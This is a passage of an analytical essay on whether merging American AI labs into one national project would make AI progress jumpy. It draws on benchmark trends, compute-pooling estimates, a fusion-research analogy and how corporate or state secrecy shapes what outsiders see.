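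These margins are about as small as the index can resolve. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 in Lee's comparison and at 169 in October, a change as large as Google's deficit. It is safer to describe the leading firms as "within a couple of months of each other" than to rank them exactly. The comparison also leaves out the firms' models that Epoch could not test.

Google's releases show one way that having several firms smooths the frontier. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 when Google released it to the public on October 13. That is a gain of nine points in about six weeks, or nearly four months of progress at dprkay's rate. Part of the gap is a difference in size, since Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper line. The overall frontier did not rise by nine points, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already raised it through that range.

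Competition makes progress smoother partly because firms release models at different times. If three equally good firms each release a model every six months, and their releases are two months apart, the best available model improves in steps of two months' progress. With only one of those firms, it would improve in steps of six months' progress. A single project could make its steps just as small, but only if it chose to release three times as often.

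Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The best of them on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap may differ for other abilities. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) thought that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. They also argued against judging models from every period by one fixed set of benchmarks.

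If a national project merged the American firms, its closest competitor might be a Chinese developer about half a year behind, at least in cybersecurity, rather than another American firm a few weeks behind. The merged project could then skip several months of intermediate systems before anyone else built them. Half a year is a guess, because it is how long ago the closed models were at GLM-5.3's level, and catching up from there could take more or less time.

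### Jumps that an average can hide

A combined index can rise steadily even when one ability improves suddenly, and the leading models are stronger in some areas than others. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Cybersecurity is the clearest candidate for a hidden step. By Epoch's figures, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, and by October the best score was 171. The best score therefore rose eight points in about a month, then six over the next half year. At the average pace for the whole period, eight points would have taken four months. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. If the step was real, competition didn't prevent it, but two companies each made most of the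 advance within weeks of each other.

On some tasks, steady improvement produces a sudden rise in success. Mantell and Stewart give the example of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. In the spring of 2026 the top models could barely beat it, but by October they won more than nine in ten games at its basic difficulty. A player who makes one fatal mistake per game always loses, while a slightly better player who makes one every other game wins half the time. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of games and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models that Epoch tested win almost none.

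Research that requires judgment may still be at the bottom of a similar curve. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. When every model fails such a test, pass-or-fail results alone don't show which ones came close. The first success could therefore look abrupt even if the underlying ability had grown gradually.

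In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) doubts that the smooth exponential describes real work. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This is a serious objection to forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but a weaker one to the claim that progress has been continuous, because Naam found slower growth in real work and no jump.

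### Mathematics in 2026

In the summer of 2025, the big news in AI mathematics was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. A year later, results on open problems began to arrive in quick succession. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists two refutations from July 2026, one of a 30-year-old conjecture on July 23 and one of the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture on July 30. On August 1, OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased version of Astra. On October 6, it published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 within a day. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

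djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

The size of this jump depends heavily on the past rate of progress it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates the historical half-life of a notable conjecture at about 100 years. At that rate, resolving 32% of a list would take 100 × log₂(1/0.68), or about 56 years. Less famous problems are solved faster. On a website that tracks the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, 111 changed status from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), although people had solved some of them years before. That is five or six a month, so solving 372 problems would take five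 to six years if OpenAI's problems were of similar difficulty.

These large figures measure how fast mathematics advanced, not how much each AI system improved on the last. The results came from at least two companies over several months. Steady improvement in AI could also have produced them, for two reasons.

The first is that mathematicians count a problem as either solved or unsolved. A model that gets nine-tenths of the way to a proof adds nothing to the count. If many famous problems are about equally hard for AI, a steadily improving model will solve very few for years and then many in a short time.

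A company can also raise the count by trying more problems. OpenAI estimated that finding its ten August solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens (the units of text for which it charges). Willison (2026), who reads this as the cost of each problem, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many attempts failed. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed a success rate of at most 1% to 5%, which would mean at least 200 to 1,000 attempts for ten successes. With the same model and success rate, and at $2,000 per attempt, 372 successes would take about 7,400 to 37,000 attempts and cost $15 million to $74 million. OpenAI could afford that, so it could have gone from ten solved problems to 372 without a better model, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

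The frontier itself also seems to have moved quickly. In August, AI had solved only three of the 50 open problems in Epoch's FrontierMath collection, and an OpenAI researcher said that the company had tried the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions chosen in 2000, without success. Less than four months later, another company's model solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. An expert mathematician guided the work, so we can't attribute the whole difference to a stronger model, but it is still hard to explain by publication dates and extra attempts alone.

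Mowshowitz wrote in August, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that nobody outside OpenAI knew how big a step Astra was over the best released models. One could find out by giving the older models the same problems and budget. The step was modest if they solved a quarter as many, but a frontier jump in at least this ability if they solved almost none.

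The jump on October 6 was mainly in what outsiders could see. OpenAI had shown in August that an internal model could solve long-standing problems, and it then released hundreds of results on one day, regardless of when the model had found them. The results arrived together because OpenAI chose to publish them that way, and having rivals did not prevent that choice. Competition may have affected how long outsiders waited, since firms that want customers, investors and staff have a reason to show off what their unreleased models can do. Willison described the August results as OpenAI's turn to "flex", days after Anthropic had announced discoveries in cryptography.

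One would also expect Christiano's argument to be weak in mathematics. Few customers pay for proofs of famous conjectures, so no firm had to build a system that proved slightly easier ones first. But the reasoning ability behind the proofs is commercially valuable, and competing firms released a long series of intermediate models with that ability. These models gradually became more useful to programmers but solved few famous problems.

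### Would one developer have produced the same curve?

Nobody can compare this record with a world in which one organization built all frontier AI. Progress might have been just as smooth there. Under observed scaling laws, a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its developer adds computing power and data, so a single developer that increased both steadily would probably also see fairly steady improvement.

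The early part of METR's chart slightly supports this. Its first few points, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, are all OpenAI models, and they lie close to the same exponential as later models from several firms. But these models were few and often released more than a year apart, so the best released model improved in much bigger steps then than it does now.

Competition still matters if scaling laws hold. The laws predict smooth progress when inputs grow smoothly, but developers decide how fast inputs grow. Competition has pushed several firms to spend more each year and to train a model with each new batch of chips. A single project could instead save its chips for one enormous training run, and the same scaling laws would then predict a large jump in performance.

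The closest thing to a record of progress at a single developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers some of the company's unreleased models. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check these conclusions.

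METR interpreted the data as a change of slope. dprkay replotted them and thought that a substantial jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit about as well. He found it hard not to assume a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. He also gave reasons to distrust any neat line through such scores: the error bars are very large, and people design benchmarks in response to current models and train models in response to benchmarks, which could make progress look straighter than it is.

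If dprkay is right about Mythos Preview, one developer's models can jump in capability even while it has close rivals and shares a research community with them. Anthropic's competitors limited how long it was alone at the new level, but they did not make it get there more gradually.

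## How large a jump would pooling compute and researchers cause?

A merged project could train a model on the combined chips of several companies, so its first large models might be well above the earlier trend. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) give a main estimate of about two years ahead of trend, with roughly one of those years due to merging. Newer data on who uses the chips make the merger's share slightly smaller, and accounting for progress that doesn't come from chips may bring it closer to six months.

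### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, imagined a US government project that takes over private resources such as chips and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They assumed ample money and political support and looked for physical limits. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

They estimated its computing power in two ways, starting with its budget. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion today, and NASA peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion. The estimate assumes that the project spends the larger sum every year for three years, that 80% goes to hardware, and that each year's chips do 30% more computing per dollar. If all those chips then train one model for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

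Berg and Ho based their second estimate on Nvidia's sales. They projected that by the end of 2027 the United States would have chips equivalent to about 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. They calculated that a 100-day training run on all of them would use roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 500 times that of xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run Epoch knew of at the time.

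The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would limit the project before electricity did.

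A simple calculation supports the figure of two years. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year from Grok 3's size in July 2025, it would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. The national project's run would be about sixteen times larger, which is two years of growth at that rate.

Merging accounts for only part of the sixteenfold increase. In a note, Berg and Ho estimated that merging alone would give the largest project four to five times more compute, even if it devoted the same share of its chips to its biggest run. They counted that as about one year of scaling. The remaining factor of three or four depends on getting power faster and putting a much larger share of the chips into a single run.

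Government money would add little. Apollo-scale spending would only have matched what American companies were already on course to spend on AI hardware, and they now spend far more. By May 2026, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An Apollo-sized budget would therefore no longer be the sudden surge in spending that Christiano accepted as an exception to his argument.

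The stock of chips has also grown faster than Berg and Ho projected. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That makes about 14 million American H100-equivalents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate the American stock passed 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year early. (Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips, which explains some of the difference.)

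### How many years is a larger pool worth?

Suppose the leading firm's compute grows by a factor *g* every year, and a merger multiplies it by *m* at once. Without the merger, the firm would have reached the same level after *t* years, where *gᵗ* = *m*. Solving for *t* gives

years gained = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

If *m* is 4.5, Berg and Ho's middle value, and compute grows fourfold a year, the merger moves the firm ahead by 1.1 years. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the same merger moves it ahead by 1.6 years, because the firm would have needed longer to get there alone.

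Both growth rates are realistic, but for different quantities. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. When its growth slows, the jump from a merger of the same proportions will equal more years of growth than it would today.

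The pooling factor depends on how compute is divided among the firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five American labs with the most compute as of December 2025, which together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | Size of the five-lab pool relative to this lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 3.5 times |
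| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 3.9 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 5.1 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6.2 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10 times |

Pooling would increase compute by a factor of 3.5 relative to OpenAI, a little below Berg and Ho's range. That is a gain of 0.9 years if compute grows fourfold a year. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind might have had as many as 2.5 million chips, which would make it the largest firm and reduce the factor to 2.8, or about nine months. But the firm with the most chips does not always have the best model. If Anthropic has the best model, the relevant factor is 5.1 and the gain is 1.2 years.

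Epoch has not published a matching table for late 2026, but the factor has probably changed little. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold, so Anthropic has been catching up. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each end 2026 with four times the compute that OpenAI had a year earlier, and the other three labs have tripled theirs. The pool would then have 3.4 times as much compute as either leader.

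Pooling could multiply the leader's compute by a smaller factor if two companies come to dominate. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI told investors in April that it expected to have more than ten gigawatts of capacity within a year or so, and that Anthropic would have seven or eight by the end of 2027. OpenAI was pitching to investors, so its estimates may be biased. But if it ends up with 12 gigawatts and Anthropic with 7.5, merging the two would increase OpenAI's capacity by only about 60%, equivalent to about four months of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

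A government could also take chips from outside the labs. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. If 72% of them were in the United States, a project that seized all the US chips would have 6.6 times OpenAI's compute, a gain of 1.4 years. This would be nearly double the compute of the five-lab pool, but would add only five or six months. The project would also have to shut down cloud services, recommendation systems and much else that runs on those chips.

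One company could get a comparable jump without merging. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and DeepMind used less than a third of them. Google could triple DeepMind's compute by taking chips from its cloud customers and other products, though it has strong commercial reasons not to.

### Chips are only part of progress

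The formula gives the gain in years of compute growth, but AI progress also comes from methods that get more out of each operation. Suppose that each year compute grows fourfold and better methods triple the value of an operation. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and a pooling factor of 3.5 is worth ln(3.5)/ln(12) years, or about six months. The threefold rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement in methods reduces the gain below 0.9 years.

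Merging would also combine what the labs know. Suppose three equally good labs each had private techniques that made training 1.5 times as efficient, with no overlap between them. Merging would give each lab the other two labs' techniques, so the merged lab would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as efficient as any one of them was. At twelvefold yearly growth, that equals about four months of progress. Real labs share so many ideas through papers and job changes that the overlap must be large, though outsiders can't tell how large. Similar benchmark scores don't reveal the overlap, since two labs could reach the same score with the same techniques or with different ones of equal value.

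Pooling researchers brings a similar gain. A merger gives one project several times as many researchers as the leading firm had, although the total number stays the same. The researchers can also stop repeating one another's experiments.

On these assumptions, the whole package is worth between six months and a year and a half of progress. At METR's late-2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. A model that can do 27-hour tasks would be followed by one that can do two weeks of full-time work with a six-month jump, or nearly seven weeks with a one-year jump. That would be a big step for anyone relying on safety tests of the previous model, but it is still far smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looks for in the history of technology.

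### Why the gain comes once, and slowly

Absorbing every lab gives a project a one-time increase in compute. After that, its compute grows only as fast as it can buy or requisition new chips, and eventually only as fast as factories make them.

The leading firms are approaching the same limit without a merger. In its May article, Epoch AI considered two leading firms that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. A merger would make some of that concentration happen sooner, leaving the project less room to grow faster than the chip supply.

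The project also couldn't use the whole pool right away. Berg and Ho point out that developers prepare for a much larger training run with experiments and trial runs, which take time however many chips are available. They think this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and human effort than expected.

Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs also need different software. Anthropic uses all three, along with AMD's chips, and its stock-market prospectus describes a system that decides which jobs run on which chips. That system took "years of significant investment to build", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Training a single model across all these chips at once would be even harder than assigning separate jobs to them.

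The pooled chips are also spread across many sites. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's compute, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the five-lab pool amounted to twelve such campuses. The project would have to train one model across distant sites or wait for a bigger site. Many of the chips are also already in use. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products, which have around a billion users.

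If the project needed nine months to make full use of the pool, and trained a series of larger models along the way, the gain would be spread over those nine months. Progress would be roughly twice as fast as usual during that time and then return to close to its old rate, which few people would call a discontinuity.

The managers could still cause a jump by saving the chips for a single run. Suppose a typical firm gives a tenth of its compute to its largest run, and the merged project, with 3.5 times as much compute, gives four-tenths. The project's largest run is then 3.5 × 4 = 14 times bigger than the firm's, which equals 1.9 years of growth at fourfold a year. More than half of those 1.9 years comes from how the managers divide up the chips. A single firm could make the same choice today, though competition discourages it.

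### When AI does the research

So far, extra chips have meant bigger training runs. They could matter more once AI does much of the research, because a project with 3.5 times the chips could then also run 3.5 times as many AI researchers and give them 3.5 times as much compute for experiments.

A simple model helps here. Let *A* be the quality of AI methods and *C* the compute that a project spends on research. Suppose methods improve at the rate

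d*A*/d*t* = *C*^λ × *f*(*A*)

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding compute speeds up research. Doubling the compute doubles the speed of research if λ is 1, but makes research only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The function *f*(*A*) covers everything that makes research easier or harder as methods improve.

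In this model, multiplying *C* by *m* divides the time between any two levels of *A* by *m*^λ. If the leading firm alone would need twelve months for some stretch of progress, a merged project with 3.5 times the firm's research compute throughout would need 12/3.5^λ months.

| λ | Time the merged project needs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.4 months |
| 0.5 | 6.4 months |
| 0.3 | 8.2 months |
| 0 | 12 months |

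So the merger now speeds up research for as long as the project keeps its advantage in chips, rather than giving only a one-time gain. Diminishing returns weaken this effect in two ways. A low λ means the extra AI researchers mostly hinder one another. And if good ideas quickly become scarce, so that *f*(*A*) falls, the merged project soon reaches a level of ability where progress is slow for everyone, and the leading firm would have reached nearly the same level a little later without the merger. If instead each improvement makes the next one easier, a head start of a few months could become a very large difference in ability.

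Faster research can make the steps between models larger, though it is not a jump in itself, because some parts of AI development take a fixed amount of time. If a training run lasts 100 days and research goes twice as fast during it, each new model includes twice as many improvements over the last. A single project would have to stagger its training runs to keep the steps small.

This amplifier seems to be partly in place already. In October 2026, METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to a summary by the website Globaia. Most of that came from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. As long as that is true, the supply of good human researchers limits how much a project gains from extra chips.

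The number of AI workers that existing firms can run is also growing quickly. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a merger that multiplies a project's AI workforce by 3.5 gives it the workforce it would have had ten months later without merging.

### Could merging slow progress down?

All of this assumes that the merged project is as well run as the firms it replaces. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, leaves open whether the speedup from pooled compute would outweigh other effects. It predicts that a centralized project would be more bureaucratic and suggests that having fewer projects could reduce innovation. A centralized project might also provoke China into slowing the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Berg and Ho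 similarly worried that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips just when the government wanted them most.

One reply to the note argued that an AI lab's speed depends on management, through thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run first and how to fix a failing training run. A badly run lab could make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of the budget. When several labs compete, the frontier reflects the best management among them, whereas a merged project has only one management, good or bad. One of the note's authors tentatively agreed that merging was more likely to slow progress than to speed it up, but might have changed position if the gain in compute were large enough.

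Having several labs can make the leader considerably faster than average. Suppose labs' speeds vary with their management, with a standard deviation of 25% of the average. The fastest of five labs will typically be about 29% faster than average. A merged project with average management would then be about 22% slower than the leader it replaced.

That estimate is fair only if the merged project has average management. If the government put the leading lab's managers in charge and let them keep their methods, the loss could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because nobody knows how well those managers would run an organization several times the size of their own under political appointees.

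### What happened in fusion research?

Another critic of Forethought's note thought centralization would slow AI massively, and cited nuclear fusion as a precedent. In the critic's account, many fusion projects were running in the 1960s and people were learning quickly. Then one faction worked out how the performance of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that confines hot fuel with magnets, should improve with size. They argued for building one very large tokamak instead of many small devices, and mostly won the competition for government funding for about half a century. The critic suspects that far better designs exist and that nobody found them because the money went elsewhere.

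The history only partly supports this comparison. It is still interesting because AI also has scaling laws, and a merged project would be tempted to spend everything on a larger version of what already works.

Fusion ran into trouble well before the 1960s, while researchers were still trying many designs. *50 Years of Fusion Research* (Meade 2009) recounts that in the early 1950s they expected a quick solution and proposed many inventive approaches, on a budget of just $56 million for 1951 to 1958. By the middle of the decade they had found that the hot fuel was unstable, but optimism returned. In February 1968 one scientist thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might supply the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, a forecast reprinted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. This fits the critic's picture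 of a field that seemed to be moving fast, but it also suggests that researchers were underestimating the problem.

The US Department of Energy continued to fund stellarators, a more complicated magnetic design, alongside tokamaks, according to a piece in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Its writer, who plainly prefers tokamaks, describes the stellarators' results as "lackluster" at best and says that successive tokamaks kept getting better. If that is right, at least one alternative to the tokamak received funding and did badly.

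There are other explanations for the slow progress. Tight research budgets held back the American program, according to Physics Today's *How long is the fuse on fusion?*. Fusion may also have centralized because it was hard and needed expensive machines, in which case the slow progress led to centralization rather than the other way around. Another reader of the note replied to the critic that the recent boom in fusion startups followed advances in magnets, electronics and manufacturing that nobody had in the 1960s. The critic answered that the new magnets had merely made the same strategy cheap enough for private investors.

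Nobody can rule out that a better design went unfunded, so the critic may still be right. But fusion is weak evidence that a merger would slow AI progress in the first few years after it. Fusion researchers had no working product when they chose the tokamak, whereas AI developers would be merging around a method that is still improving rapidly. Ignoring alternatives would slow progress later, if that method stopped improving and nobody had developed another.

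### How long would the gain last?

A merger could produce an early jump and then slower progress. Suppose it immediately adds 1.1 years' worth of progress, but progress is then 25% slower than it would have been with separate firms. After *t* years, the merged project has made 1.1 + 0.75*t* years' worth of progress, and the separate firms would have made *t*. The two are equal after 4.4 years, when 0.25*t* = 1.1, and the merged project is behind from then on.

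| Initial gain | Used up if progress is 10% slower | 25% slower | 50% slower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 years | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 0.9 years | 9 years | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.1 years | 11 years | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |

Whether the merger brings AGI closer therefore depends on how far away AGI is. If the separate firms would have taken two years to build it, a merged project with a 1.1-year gain and a 25% slowdown would take 1.2 years. If they would have taken eight years, the merged project would take 9.2.

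AI-run research could cancel the slowdown from bureaucracy. With 3.5 times the chips, a project makes up for a 25% loss of speed if λ is at least 0.23, since 3.5^0.23 is about 1.33 and 1.33 × 0.75 is about 1. Above that value, the merged project would be faster than the leading firm and would never lose its initial gain. This applies only once AI does nearly all the research. Before then, human managers and researchers do much of the work, and extra chips can't replace them.

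The effect on takeoff therefore depends heavily on when the labs merge. If the government merged them several years before AGI, the jump would come while AI was still fairly weak, and worse management might cancel out the gain before takeoff began. If it merged them in response to the first signs that AI could do research by itself, when officials would be most alarmed, the extra chips would arrive just as they were becoming most useful.

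## Could a secretive project make large jumps that outsiders do not see?

A single project could improve its AI smoothly and still surprise almost everyone if it stopped showing outsiders its models. Competing firms keep secrets too, but they lose revenue and customers when they hold back their best models. A state-funded project without close rivals would lose much less by doing so. It could not hide everything, though, and foreign spies might know more about its progress than the country's own voters.

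### Why do competing firms release their models?

A firm that keeps its best model to itself earns no customer revenue from it, while rivals with slightly worse models win those customers and have more to spend on the next generation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, lists this among the forces that shorten a leader's advantage in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He adds that talented people and investors prefer the project they know to be ahead, which gives the leader a reason to publicize its progress.

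Releases have become much more frequent as more developers have entered the field. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, found that flagship models from seven large developers came out 38 days apart on average in 2023 and 14 days apart in 2025. Many of these models did not set records, so the best available model improved less often than new models came out.

Firms also have reasons to keep a model internal. They can use it to speed up their AI research while rivals can't, and rivals can't train a cheaper model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. Serving customers also takes chips, about half of OpenAI's. A state project that inherited a similar split and served no customers could roughly double its research compute without buying more chips.

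A competing firm has to weigh these benefits against lost sales, but a project that relies on government funding has few sales to lose. Forethought similarly argues that competition pushes developers to sell better products sooner and to more people, an incentive that a single project would not naturally have. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But officials could reverse this policy, whereas a firm with rivals has to sell to survive.

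Security gives a state project another reason to release less. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, says that nobody can connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. If the government created the project to stay ahead of China, its security staff would have a strong argument for keeping the best model offline.

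Even so, a secretive project would probably release something. Officials would want the economic benefits, industries that had lost access would lobby to get it back, and a weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. These are reasons to reveal some abilities when it suits the government, but they don't create pressure to reveal the latest model every couple of months.

### How does silence turn smooth progress into a jump?

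If ability doubles every *d* months and outsiders see the best model once every *n* months, each model they see is 2^(*n*/*d*) times as capable as the last. METR's latest doubling time for time horizons gives *d* = 3.6. The last column of this table starts from the 27-hour tasks that the best public models could do in November 2026.

| Time between disclosures | Step that outsiders see | Time horizon of the next model they see |
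| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 40 hours (one working week) |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours (two weeks) |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours (nearly seven weeks) |
| 18 months | 32 times | 864 hours (about five months) |

The project's own staff would see the same gradual improvement in every row. They might see smaller steps than a firm's employees do today. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers tend to change internal systems continuously, because those systems have no launch dates and no customers who need stable versions. Secrecy could therefore coincide with smoother progress at the frontier and a larger jump visible to outsiders.

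The size of the jumps outsiders see depends on how often the project publishes results, not on how old the published results are. Suppose it publishes every two months, but always about a model that is a year old. Each model outsiders see is 1.5 times as capable as the last, just as it would be if the project published promptly. The best secret model is at least ten times as capable as the newest one they know about, but they see no larger jump until something closes that gap, such as a leak, a war or a decision to publish everything at once.

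On AI Impacts' scale, a project that progresses at a steady pace but shares no results for a year produces a one-year jump. Secrecy during takeoff could produce a larger one. If AI began to do most of the research and the doubling time fell to 1.8 months just as the project stopped sharing results, the next twelve months would bring a hundredfold increase, or two years of progress at the old rate. Outsiders who extended the old curve would underestimate the increase by a factor of ten.

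Other developers limit how much a secretive project can surprise outsiders. If an American project reveals nothing for eighteen months while a Chinese developer stays six months behind it and keeps publishing, outsiders will have seen the Chinese models improve, so the unveiling will be a jump of about three times rather than 32. Chinese developers might fall further behind, however, because they have probably relied partly on distilling American models and would have less to copy once these left the market. A worldwide project would remove this limit on surprise, because no other developer would be publishing.

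### How far behind are outsiders now?

Competition has not ended secrecy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, assumes that developers will first run the most advanced future systems inside their own companies. Kokotajlo guessed in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that developers typically announced frontier abilities three to nine months after first achieving them.

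Two of the longest known delays come from OpenAI. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the safety group Redwood Research, Buck notes that OpenAI finished the first and largest stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before it released the model in March 2023. An early form of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, existed by November 2023, but the company kept it secret for about ten months before releasing o1 in September 2024.

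More recently, firms have often announced an ability well before letting people use it. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result in July 2025, it did not expect to release anything that good at mathematics for several months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. Outsiders had to wait for the model, but they already knew roughly what was coming. (The same happened with Astra in August 2026.)

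The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic let its staff start using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour safety review, its first before widespread internal use of a model. On April 7, it published detailed test results in its *System Card* (2026) and said it would not make the model generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to some organizations that maintain important software so they could fix those flaws. On June 9, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5.

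So outsiders learned after six weeks what Mythos Preview could do, and the general public got a model of that level after fifteen. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about 1.3-fold in six weeks and nearly double in fifteen. The gap here may have been larger, since Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a bigger jump than most of its earlier releases. Even after Fable launched, ordinary users could not see all of its abilities, because it routes certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

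The US government caused some of the delay in releasing models in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* lists export controls on Fable and restrictions on the public release of GPT-5.6. Officials who delay private firms' releases on security grounds might well be at least as cautious about releasing a model of their own.

Buck estimates that a frontier company's private information would be worth about as much to him as learning things two and a half months sooner than he otherwise would. Staff he asked at AI companies gave similar answers. He is a well-connected researcher who hears plenty of gossip, so most people are further behind. His estimate also covers everything useful for safety, such as how companies train their models to behave. He thinks employees now learn about new abilities only slightly before everyone else.

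He attributes that to competition. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because it was well ahead, and he doubts that it could do so now. If one company pulled clearly ahead again, for example because its AIs were speeding up its research, he expects that it would feel less pressure to release and that the gap would widen. This fits the record, since the two longest periods of secrecy came when OpenAI's lead was largest. But both cases come from one company, and other things have changed too. GPT-4 might have taken seven months to prepare for release even with a rival close behind.

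### How long can a project stay silent and stay ahead?

The length of a secretive project's lead limits the size of any jump outsiders see, because if rivals catch up and publish, outsiders learn of the advances anyway. Kokotajlo once argued that a project could build an overwhelming lead by hoarding its discoveries, then found a mistake in his argument. His correction, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, is useful for thinking about a merger of AI projects.

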